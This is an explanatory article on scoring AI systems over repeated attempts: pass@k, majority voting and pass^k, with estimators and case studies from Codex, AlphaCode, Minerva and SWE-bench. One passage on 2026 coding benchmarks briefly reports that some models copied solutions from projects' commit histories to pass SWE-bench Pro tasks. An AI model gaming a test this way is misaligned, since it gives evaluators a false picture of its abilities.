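# Pass@k, majority voting and pass^k: how many attempts must succeed before an AI system counts as able to do a task

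## Three ways to count a task as solved

Pass@k, majority voting and pass^k are rules for scoring an AI system that attempts the same task several times. Researchers usually use a benchmark to measure what such a system can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a way of marking each result right or wrong. The system may be a language model that writes a single answer, or an agent, which is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line or a customer database. Both kinds can solve a task once and fail it the next time with identical instructions, so the score depends on how many attempts the tester allows and how many must succeed.

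Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Majority voting counts it as solved if the most common answer among the k attempts is correct. Pass^k, read "pass hat k", counts it as solved only if all k attempts succeed. An attempt is one complete, independent run of the system on the task; papers also call it a sample, a trial or a rollout. When k is 1, all three rules give the same score, pass@1, which is the average chance of solving a task on a single attempt.

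### Why results differ from run to run

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory two runs on the same task should match word for word.

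In practice, repeated runs can differ even at temperature 0. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses unit tests (small programs that check the behaviour of code) to assess repairs of real software issues from GitHub. They paired each model with two scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools, and ran every combination ten times at its usual temperature and ten times at temperature 0. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration, and temperature 0 did not reduce the variation. Rounding in floating-point arithmetic, parallel processing and the batching of requests on a server all shift the computed probabilities slightly, which is sometimes enough to change which token is most probable.

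A single different token can change the rest of a run because the model generates each new token from all the text so far. Bjarnason and colleagues traced one case in which Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, had to change a component of the web framework Django. Two runs were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, the model chose to "search" for the component in one run and to "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, it then looked inside a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. In the second, it looked through the whole directory, found the right place and passed the tests.

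An agent's surroundings vary too. Tools can return results with different timing, and people phrase the same request in different ways. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k, uses a second language model to play the customer, so the conversation changes between runs while the underlying request stays the same.

### The success rate on one task

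Because of this variation, each task has a per-task success rate, p, which is the probability that a single attempt at it succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines p for a fixed agent and a fixed grader. Another agent will have a different p on the same task, and so will the same agent under a stricter pass mark. For example, the benchmark *Claw-Eval* (2026) scores each run on a scale, with a pass mark of 0.75. Lowering the mark to 0.60 changes the order of the models under pass^3, though not drastically (the rank correlation with the original order is 0.80).

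The value of p can vary widely within one benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three short programming problems on which OpenAI's programming model Codex had a p of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

If attempts are independent, both formulas follow at once. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is what remains, and the chance of k successes in a row is p multiplied by itself k times. For one task:

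- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

The benchmark score is the average of these values over all tasks. On the easiest of the three Codex problems, ten attempts almost certainly include a success, but all ten succeed only 35% of the time. The model fails the hardest problem 199 times in 200. Ten attempts at it have a 5% chance of at least one success and a hundred attempts have a 39% chance, so the problem still contributes substantially to a pass@100 score.

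The formulas for pass@k and pass^k assume that runs are independent, but real tests can violate this assumption. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out that repeated runs may share a prompt template or the state of a cache. If a faulty tool server ruins all ten runs in one afternoon, those runs provide little more information than a single run. Such shared conditions make runs more likely to succeed or fail together, so for the same p, the true pass@k is lower than its formula gives and the true pass^k is higher.

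### Estimating the scores from recorded attempts

Nobody observes p directly. A tester runs each task n times, counts c successes and estimates the scores from the record. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem for values of k up to 100. Their estimator for pass@k, and the matching one that Yao and colleagues gave for pass^k, are

- pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

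where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. Both consider every possible group of k runs from the record. The first gives the share of groups with at least one success, the second the share of groups with nothing but successes.

Ten attempts form 45 different pairs when k = 2. If three of the ten attempts succeeded, then both attempts failed in 21 pairs, exactly one succeeded in 21, and both succeeded in 3. The estimate of pass@2 is therefore 24/45, or 0.533, and that of pass^2 is 3/45, or 0.067. These estimators are unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the whole test they average out to the true values. This is because any two different attempts are independent, so each pair gives an unbiased estimate, and averaging over all pairs doesn't introduce bias.

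A more obvious method is to put the observed success rate c/n into the formulas for a single task. In the example, this gives 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, for pass@2, which is too low, and 0.3², or 0.09, for pass^2, which is too high. Squaring a rate amounts to drawing a run from the record, putting it back and drawing again, so the same run is drawn twice one time in ten. Both draws then have the same result, which makes at least one success less likely and two successes more likely. Milletarì and Kundu give the same explanation in terms of curvature, noting that p^k bends upwards as p rises, so chance fluctuations in the observed rate raise the average estimate of pass^k.

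The simple formula's error grows with k. For three successes in ten attempts and k = 5, Lee (2025), in *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4*, gets 0.832 from the simple formula and 0.917 from the unbiased one. Chen and colleagues found that a small gap remains even when n, the number of recorded attempts, is more than five times k. The simple formula therefore makes comparisons unfair, since a laboratory could raise a model's apparent pass@k just by recording more attempts.

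An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent with eight successes in ten trials. The estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, while the estimate of pass@8 is 100%, because any eight of those ten runs must include a success. It interprets the pass^8 estimate as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. Ten trials are too few to support that interpretation, since one more success would have raised the estimate to 20%, and two more to 100%. An agent whose true p is 0.8 has a pass^8 of 16.8%. Similarly, if no attempt succeeds, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k, but, as Milletarì and Kundu stress, that does not show that p is zero.

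### When a majority vote finds the right answer

Majority voting compares the answers from different attempts with each other, whereas pass@k and pass^k use only whether each attempt was correct. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models reason through each question many times, 40 in their main experiments. They counted only the final answers and submitted the most common one. Researchers write this score as cons@k or maj@k and also call the method consensus or self-consistency.

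Majority voting picks an answer without using an answer key, whereas pass@k assumes that someone can recognise a success. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of a system whose best attempt is picked by an oracle that already knows the unit tests. A programmer without such tests would have k programs and no sure way to tell which of them works.

Majority voting requires answers that can be compared. Two runs that both end in "18" count as two votes for the same answer, but two correct programs or valid proofs will rarely match line for line, so their votes don't add up. Wang and colleagues therefore restrict the method to problems with a fixed set of possible answers. They add that it could extend to free text, given a good test of whether two texts agree.

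The condition for success goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about groups that choose between two options. As the group grows, the majority becomes more likely to be right if each voter is right with probability above one half, and more likely to be wrong if that probability is below one half. *Odds Law* (2026) bounds how fast this happens. If each attempt is right with probability p above one half, a majority vote among k attempts is wrong with probability at most exp(−2k(p − ½)²). With p = 0.6 and 201 attempts, that is under 2%.

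When a question has more than two possible answers, as most do, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes. As k grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that the vote returns this answer with probability at least 1 − (A − 1)·exp(−kγ²/2), where A is the number of possible answers and γ is the gap in probability between the most common answer and the runner-up.

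Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. The right answer leads by 20 points, and the bound guarantees that a vote over 400 attempts will return it more than 99% of the time. Now suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and other wrong answers 15% of the time. The model is right more often than in the first case, but a large vote will almost always return the wrong answer. The vote therefore does worse than a single attempt, which succeeds 40% of the time, even though pass@8 on the same question is 98%.

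If p, the chance that a single attempt is correct, exceeds one half, no wrong answer can overtake the right one in a majority vote. Below that level, the result also depends on how the errors are distributed. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes the extremes: a right answer that appears only 20% of the time still wins if all the wrong answers differ from each other, but it must appear more than half the time if they are all identical. A systematic misreading that keeps producing the same wrong answer therefore harms a vote far more than careless slips that produce different ones.

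Voting also stops improving at some point. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimates that identifying the most common answer with 95% confidence takes at most about 4/d² attempts, where d is the difference in probability between the top two answers. If that difference is 0.2, it takes at most about 100 attempts. Once the most common answer is clear, more attempts hardly change the result, whereas pass@k keeps rising as long as there are tasks the model solves only rarely.

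### Two agents with the same average

All three rules give an average over tasks, and tasks differ in p. Two invented agents illustrate how much that matters. Agent A has p = 0.5 on every task in a benchmark, while agent B has p = 1 on half of the tasks and p = 0 on the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on each task | 0.5 on all tasks | 1 on half, 0 on half |
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
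| pass@8 | 99.6% | 50% |
| pass^8 | 0.4% | 50% |
| Majority vote of 8 | 50% to 97% | 50% |

Agent A has a 1 in 256 chance of failing all eight attempts and the same chance of succeeding on all eight. Repetition doesn't change agent B's results, because every attempt at a given task ends the same way. The last row gives a range because agent A's score depends on whether its wrong answers agree. It scores 50% if it always makes the same mistake on a task and a coin flip settles ties, and 97% if no two of its wrong answers agree.

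A test with one attempt per task cannot distinguish these agents, but someone who can check results and try again would much prefer A, while someone who has to rely on every result would prefer B. Pass@8 and pass^8 depend on how p varies across tasks, so they cannot be calculated from pass@1 alone.

If an agent's pass@1 on a benchmark is m, its pass@k must lie between m and 1 − (1 − m)^k, and its pass^k between m^k and m. Agents A and B in the example are at opposite ends of both ranges. Extra attempts don't help on tasks that an agent always or never solves, so for a given average success rate, they help most when the agent is equally likely to solve every task.

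Real systems fall in between. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, had a pass@1 of 34.4% with one of the scaffolds. If it had the same chance of solving every task, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. The measured values were 52.9% and 15.5%. The model must therefore have had a very high or very low chance of solving many of the 500 tasks, and a chance somewhere in between on the rest.

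*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough real counterpart to agents A and B. It tested a range of models on 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 scored 57.37% on pass@1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 66.50%, a gap of 9 points. On pass^20 they scored 17.60% and 47.53%, a gap of 30 points. The published standard errors help to explain why the gap widened. They imply that success rates on individual tasks had a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points for Kimi-K3 and 43 for Claude Opus 5. The highest possible values given their pass@1 scores are 49 and 47, so Claude Opus 5 was much closer to agent B's all-or-nothing pattern.

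*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that, for large k, the number of tasks with a success rate p close to zero determines how fast a benchmark's pass@k keeps rising. A task with p = 0.001 will most likely show no success in 200 attempts, just like a task with p = 0, but 5,000 attempts would solve it with a probability above 99%. Two people testing the same model may therefore disagree about whether it can do the task because one ran 200 attempts and the other 5,000. For the same reason, judging any announcement that an AI system has acquired an ability requires knowing which counting rule the claim relies on.

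## Codex and repeated sampling: one correct program is enough

Until about 2019, most researchers who had models write longer programs graded the results like translations, by how closely the text matched a reference program. This penalises correct code that is written differently. For example, "if (b)" and "if (b == true)" do the same thing but don't match. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) instead ran each program on test cases and counted it as correct if it produced the right outputs.

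Their system turned pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary English, into C++. A translation model proposed up to 100 versions of each line, and a search tried combinations of them, starting with the most probable. The search had a fixed budget of trials, each of which let it compile one program and run it on a few public test cases. Kulal and colleagues reported the "success rate at B", the share of tasks solved within B trials. It rose from about 25% without search to 44.7% with 100 trials. Other papers that used the same dataset also set a budget. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) compared search methods by the share of problems they solved within B attempts, and *Graph-based, Self-Supervised Program Repair from Diagnostic Feedback* (2020) reported 31.4% with 10 trials and 38.5% with 100 on problems new to the model.

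Chen and colleagues, whose work on Codex made pass@k the standard metric for generated code, credit it to Kulal's team, but the two rules differ in how many programs are scored. The SPoC system used the public tests to choose one final program, which then also had to pass hidden tests. Under pass@k, all k programs are run on the tests that decide the score, and the problem counts as solved if at least one passes.

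### Codex on HumanEval

Codex was a GPT language model that OpenAI trained further on public Python code from GitHub. To test it, Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. For each problem, the model gets the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem check the result. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published ones, and those solutions could have been in Codex's training data.

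The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, 46.8% with ten, and 70.2% with 100 (a table in the same paper gives 72.3%). GPT-3, the general language model on which OpenAI had built Codex, solved none.

The best temperature depends on k. For a mid-sized version of Codex, a temperature of 0.2 gave the highest pass@1 and 0.8 the highest pass@100, so choosing the temperature for pass@100 means accepting a lower pass@1. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of them has to work.

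### Choosing one program without the tests

A programmer who uses Codex to complete code while typing has no unit tests for the next function and wants to see one suggestion, not a hundred. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how often they could pick a working program without running the tests. They give the clearest figures for Codex-S, a version with further training on correct, self-contained functions:

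| Codex-S on HumanEval | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 37.7% |
| 100 attempts, one chosen without the tests | 44.5% |
| 100 attempts, one chosen with the tests | 77.5% |

To choose a program without the tests, they took the one with the highest average log-probability per token, meaning the one whose tokens the model had assigned the highest probability on average. They also tried using a second model to estimate how well each program matched the original description. This worked better than choosing at random but worse than using the average log-probability.

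The table distinguishes between having a correct program among the attempts and being able to pick it out, which a pass@100 score does not. For Codex-S, going from 1 attempt to 100 raised the share of problems with at least one correct program by 40 percentage points, but the share for which the selection method found a correct program rose by only 7 points.

Even a few tests can close most of this gap. Chen and colleagues used APPS, a collection of harder programming problems that each come with three example inputs and outputs. They generated 1,000 programs per problem and kept those that handled all three examples correctly. On the introductory problems, a single submission from the remaining programs succeeded 22.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for a single unfiltered attempt. Submitting all 1,000 would have solved 25.0% of the problems.

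### AlphaCode's ten submissions

DeepMind's AlphaCode used the same kind of filter on a much larger scale. DeepMind built it for programming contests, where participants see a few example tests but their programs must pass hidden ones. Contests also penalise wrong submissions, so a system can't simply submit every program it generates. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) therefore defines n@k, the percentage of problems solved when the system generates k programs and submits only n of them. Pass@k is the special case in which n equals k. For AlphaCode, n was 10 and k went up to a million.

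To cut a million programs down to ten, the system first ran them all on the example tests. This removed about 99%, which could still leave thousands. A second model then generated new inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs on them. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. Li, Choi and colleagues suggest that this order worked best because correct programs tend to behave alike, whereas programs can be wrong in many different ways.

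The grouping is a form of majority voting that works for programs, because it counts votes for their outputs instead of their text.

With ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode's best version solved 21.0% of its validation problems when it generated 1,000 programs for each and 34.2% when it generated a million. These results required both filtering steps. Without them, generating more programs did not help, because ten random picks from a million programs are no better than ten from a thousand. Even with them, AlphaCode solved far fewer problems than a perfect choice from the same programs would have.

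DeepMind's best-known claim about AlphaCode is that it ranked on average within the top 54.3% of human programmers in ten simulated Codeforces contests, each with more than 5,000 participants. It needed 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. Without the limit of ten submissions per problem, it needed 28.8 for each solved problem and moved up only to the top 48.8%. AlphaCode generated an enormous number of programs to achieve its ranking but submitted few of them. Human contestants may also submit more than once, with the same penalty for errors, so the ranking is a fairer comparison than a pass@k score would have been.

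### 250 attempts at real software issues

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) applied repeated sampling to a wider range of tasks, including SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues that a model can fix by editing a single file. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one fix passed the tests for 56% of them. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, but the experiment is still the standard demonstration that many attempts by a weak model can beat one attempt by a strong one.

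Repeated sampling can also be cheaper. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for about $11 in total. One attempt per issue with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the same agent software, solved 26.7% for $51.

Brown and colleagues also tested math problems written in ordinary language, which have no unit tests. Here the results depended almost entirely on how the final answer was selected from the attempts. On a sample from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts, and to 98.4% in 10,000. The team then selected answers by majority vote, by the score of a reward model (a second model trained to rate answers), and by a vote weighted with those scores. The best result from these methods rose only from 40.5% of problems correct with 100 attempts to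 41.4% with 10,000.

Rare correct answers can't win a majority vote. A reward model could in principle recognise them, but the one in this experiment did not do so reliably. To check whether such answers were just lucky guesses, with nothing in them to recognise, the team read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to a set of easier word problems. More than 90% of the reasoning was sound, even on problems that the model seldom solved, so a better verifier would have had sound reasoning to recognise.

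### Predicting pass@k for large k

Recording 10,000 attempts per problem takes a lot of computation, so researchers have tried to predict pass@k from fewer. Such predictions also matter for safety, because a harmful answer that a model gives once in 10,000 attempts will appear regularly if millions of people use the model. Brown and colleagues found that the formula exp(a·k^b), with a and b both negative, fitted most of their pass@k curves well, but fitted some results on formal proofs poorly.

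A simpler and widely used method plots the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k for small k, fits a straight line and extends it to larger k. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this often fails. The points on the plot all come from the same recorded attempts, so they are not independent, although the fitting method assumes they are. The trend at small k can also differ from the trend at large k. A rising straight line also eventually predicts a pass@k above 100%.

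Their own method estimates how the per-task success rate p varies across the benchmark. It assumes that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. It then finds the parameters that make the recorded successes most likely and averages 1 − (1 − p)^k over the resulting curve. This average has an exact form:

- pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

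where B is the beta function. For large k, the share of unsolved tasks shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). If α is 0.3, for instance, ten times as many attempts cut that share in half. A small α means that many tasks have a success rate close to zero.

Kazdan and colleagues gave each method a total of 10,000 attempts to spread over a whole dataset, then compared its predictions with the results of 10,000 attempts per problem. Their own method predicted those results much more accurately than the earlier methods. It assumes that every task has a success rate above zero, so its predictions always approach 100% as the number of attempts grows. This assumption may not hold for a real benchmark. In tests by Brown and colleagues, the Pythia family of language models solved none of the problems in CodeContests, AlphaCode's collection of contest problems, in 10,000 attempts at each.

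### Two criticisms of pass@k

In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that pass@k makes a system that rarely succeeds look strong. He compares an AI agent to a 20-sided die that succeeds when it lands on 20. Its pass@100 is 99.4%, even though its pass@1, the chance that a single roll succeeds, is only 5%. He thinks people who use agents are not happy with a tool that worked once in ten tries. They also tend to need several steps in a row to succeed, and he considers pass^k a much better metric for that.

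The die illustrates the problem well for a single task, but many of the tasks in a benchmark may have a success rate near zero. On the hardest group of APPS problems, Codex solved only 3.2% even with 1,000 attempts per problem. Brooker's claim that some value of k, usually a fairly low one, can make anything look good therefore does not hold for a whole benchmark.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) criticise pass@k as a way of ranking models in *Don't Pass@k*. They ran 11 models 80 times on problems from recent mathematics competitions and measured how many attempts per problem it took for each metric's ranking to settle. The ranking by average accuracy settled after about 44 attempts on HMMT 2025 and 27 on BrUMO 2025, while the ranking by the best version of pass@k took about 70 and 49.

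Suppose a model fails a problem in all eight attempts, then succeeds once in eight when the test is repeated. Its average accuracy on that problem rises from 0 to 12.5%, but its pass@8 rises from 0 to 100%. In a competition with only a few dozen problems, a few such lucky successes can change how the models rank.

However, the test by Hariri and colleagues favored pass@1, because it treated the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 attempts as the correct one. A metric that measures something else will naturally need more attempts to produce the same ranking, and a different ranking may be valid. For example, agents A and B in the previous section have the same pass@1 but very different values of pass@8. Average accuracy can also need many attempts to separate similar models. In a simulation with 30 questions, the team needed about 200 attempts per question to tell a model with a true average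 of 60.8% from one with 62.1% at their 95% confidence threshold.

### When the user has a verifier

Defenders of pass@k can reply that it measures exactly what a user gets if that user has a verifier, which checks whether an attempt is correct. A mathematician might ask a model for 10,000 proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proof checker accepts only valid proofs. The checker rejects the failures automatically, so they waste only computing time. For this person, the model's pass@10,000 is its real success rate. When Brown and colleagues tested models on Lean proofs, the small Llama-3-8B-Instruct, given many attempts, outperformed a single attempt by OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o. Brooker accepts this exception for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no person in the loop, though he thinks such tasks are uncommon.

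The reply is weaker for software repair. In the SWE-bench Lite experiment, the same tests identified the successful fix and decided the score. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that developers wrote each test in benchmarks of this kind to validate one specific, real code change. Someone with a new bug report usually has no such test and would have to write one or read through up to 250 proposed fixes, so the 56% is an upper limit on what they would get from the model. AlphaCode's ten submissions come closer to real use, because the system chose them using information that every contestant has.

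### Tests that accept wrong programs

Even a user with tests may receive a wrong program, because most unit tests check only a few inputs. Li, Choi and colleagues picked 50 HumanEval problems that one of their smaller models had solved within 200 attempts, and read one passing program for each. They judged 30% of these programs to be wrong, compared with 60% for APPS. They reduced the rate on their own dataset from 62% to 4%, mainly by generating many more tests.

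These false positives limit what repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose an attempt produces a correct program with probability p and a wrong program that passes the tests with probability f. A user who keeps going until something passes will end up with a correct program with probability p/(p + f), however many attempts that takes. With a limit of k attempts, the chance of receiving a correct program is

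- p/(p + f) × (1 − (1 − p − f)^k)

Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of being correct (p) and a 1% chance of being wrong but passing the tests (f). Then 200 attempts include at least one correct program 98.2% of the time, and a benchmark with the same tests would record a success 99.8% of the time. A user who takes the first program that passes gets a correct one 66.5% of the time.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on HumanEval. They used the original tests to choose a program, then checked it with HumanEval+, which adds many more tests to the same problems. Weaker models produced false positives more often than stronger ones. For several of the weaker models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's score on a single attempt, so no number of attempts could bring these models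 level with GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues also penalized wrong programs, since a hidden bug can do more harm than having no program. In their simulation, a correct program earned one point, a false positive lost between zero and eight points, and no program scored zero. With a realistic penalty for false positives, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even though extra attempts lost no points, and for some weak models it was zero. Problems that need many attempts are usually hard, and on hard problems a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

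Most of the effect came from a subset of HumanEval problems with particularly poor tests, so better tests would raise the limit. The defence of pass@k therefore holds fully for proof checkers, but for code it depends on how good the tests are. Brown and colleagues found that for 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite issues, the same fix could pass the tests on one run and fail them on another, so a doubtful fix has many chances to pass when a model has 250 attempts. Their overall results were similar without these issues.

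### What coding benchmarks report in 2026

The main dispute about coding benchmarks in 2026 has been over the tasks and their tests. In February, OpenAI wrote in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its problems or solutions in training, and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited SWE-bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes.

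Some of the flaws the audit found would distort pass@k more than pass@1. For 9.4% of the tasks, the most common issue OpenAI's human reviewers named was tests that miss part of the requested feature, while its automated review put the figure at 4.1%. Each additional attempt at such a task is another chance for an incomplete fix to pass. Other tests were too strict and required details that the task description never mentioned. A model that makes many attempts is more likely to match such a detail by luck.

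Headline scores no longer come with a k. OpenAI states that the pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but it does not say how many attempts the models had at each task. "Pass rate" usually means one submission per task, but a system can still generate many fixes, use its own tests to choose one and submit only that, much as the SPoC system did in 2019. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents the hardware behind its own runs because infrastructure can affect the results, and the number of attempts should be documented too. If the 80.3% comes from single attempts, the 2021 Codex score that also allowed one attempt per task is 28.8%, not 70.2%.

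## The MATH forecasts of 2021 and a score reached by majority vote

The accuracy of a benchmark forecast also depends on the counting rule used for the published result. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who had helped create the MATH benchmark, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best accuracy any AI system would reach on it by June of each of the next four years. They predicted 12.7% for June 2022. The actual result was 50.3%, which Google's model Minerva reached by majority vote among 64 attempts at each problem. With one attempt per problem, it scored 33.6%.

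### A benchmark with one final answer per problem

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions and set aside 5,000 for testing. Each problem has one final answer, such as 2/3, which makes both automatic marking and voting possible. Software compares the model's answer with the key, treats equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same, and gives no marks for reasoning.

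The best model in 2021 scored 6.9% on MATH. Larger models did only slightly better than small ones, and at that rate a model would have needed about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%, while GPT-3 had fewer than 10^12. Models also did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering, so there was little sign yet that sampling many written solutions would help.

For comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had one hour and no calculator. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics solved 8. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 and missed the other two through small arithmetic errors.

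### What the forecasters predicted

The forecasters worked on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Their combined forecast was that the best score on MATH would be 12.7% in June 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress by 2025.

As Steinhardt later described the rules, the result was the highest accuracy credibly claimed for any machine-learning system that did not train on the test problems or use a calculator. One of MATH's creators explained that calculators were banned because a model with one could try 1,000 options on many problems until one worked, which no longer tests problem solving. Steinhardt mentioned no limit on the number of attempts in either of his two reviews of the forecasts, and he accepted the 64-attempt score in full.

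Another prediction from before Minerva, about when AI would exceed 90% on MATH, explicitly allowed "a model/ensemble of models". That wording clearly covers a vote among different models, but Minerva's 64 votes all came from one model.

### Self-consistency

Self-consistency, the voting method that Minerva used, did not exist when the forecasters made their predictions. Wang and colleagues published it in March 2022. It builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes a few worked examples so that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers had usually generated one solution per problem at temperature 0. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 at a higher temperature and chose the most common final answer.

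In one of their examples, a 60-mile bike trip has two stops, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between them. At temperature 0, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one sampled solution, the model subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. In another, it worked out that the second stop was at mile 45, subtracted 20 and also got 25. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even very different ones, lead to the same final answer more often than faulty ones do.

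On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, voting raised PaLM-540B's score from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weaker models gained less. UL2, which has 20 billion parameters, went from 4.1% to 7.3%. Weighting each vote by the probability PaLM assigned to the solution gave 74.1%, no better than a plain count, because PaLM assigned similar probabilities to correct and incorrect solutions.

The gain from voting depended on variety in the reasoning. Google's LaMDA-137B scored 17.1% on GSM8K with one answer per problem. When it answered each problem 40 times at temperature 0, with the prompt's examples reshuffled each time, a majority vote scored only 19.2%. A vote among 40 sampled solutions scored 27.7%. Wang and colleagues call their method a "self-ensemble", since one model supplies all the votes, and found that it worked much better than combining answers from several models.

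The winning answer was right more often when a larger share of attempts agreed on it, so a user could treat a narrow win as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

### Minerva's scores under different rules

Google built Minerva by training PaLM further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* reports that the largest of three Minerva models, with 540 billion parameters, scored 33.6% on MATH with one answer per problem and 50.3% with a majority vote among 64 answers. PaLM of the same size had scored 8.8%, so the extra training added about 25 percentage points and the vote another 17.

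Voting helped enough to reverse the order of the models. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 43.4% with a vote, about 10 points more than the largest model scored with one answer. The team tested this mid-sized model under the widest range of rules:

| Minerva 62B on MATH | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One answer at temperature 0 | 27.6% |
| Most common of 256 answers | 43.4% |
| Any of the five most common of 256 answers | 64.9% |
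| Any of 256 answers (pass@256) | 84.5% |

The third row mixes voting and pass@k, because it narrows 256 attempts to the five answers with the most votes and then uses the answer key to check whether any of them is right. Hugging Face's *math benchmark test saturation*, a ranked list of MATH scores, includes this 64.9% in the same column as ordinary scores. Minerva 62B, a 2022 model, therefore ranks above a version of GPT-4 that scored 60.8% without running code. Minerva's majority-vote score would put it far below that version of GPT-4.

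The first row is not quite pass@1 for the attempts that went into the vote, because it was measured at temperature 0, where a model usually does better than on an average attempt at the higher temperature that voting needs. In a separate comparison that marked answers more strictly, Minerva 62B scored 26.5% at temperature 0, 21.8% on a single sampled attempt, and 42.0% by majority vote. Choosing the sampled solution with the highest probability under the model, a method close to the one that worked best for Codex, gave only 23.8%.

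Another problem with pass@256 is that it counts correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. The team looked at problems where the majority vote had failed and a single correct answer among the 256 had secured the pass, and estimated that about 30% of those answers rested on faulty reasoning. Excluding such cases, it estimated pass@256 at somewhere above 68%. The team gave this as one reason for reporting majority votes and single answers as its main results, since lucky guesses affect them less.

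### Where voting levels off

Minerva reached 97% of its large-k voting accuracy with 64 attempts per problem on MATH and 16 on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues likewise recommend starting with 5 or 10 attempts, which bring most of the gain. In their tests, UL2 averaged 19.7% accuracy on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, with one sampled attempt, 24.9% with five, 25.3% with ten and 26.9% with 40.

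If the 97% also held for the largest Minerva, unlimited voting would have raised its score from 50.3% to only about 52%. Extra votes matter mainly on problems where the two leading answers are close. On these problems, more votes make the answer that is slightly ahead more likely to win, whether it is right or wrong.

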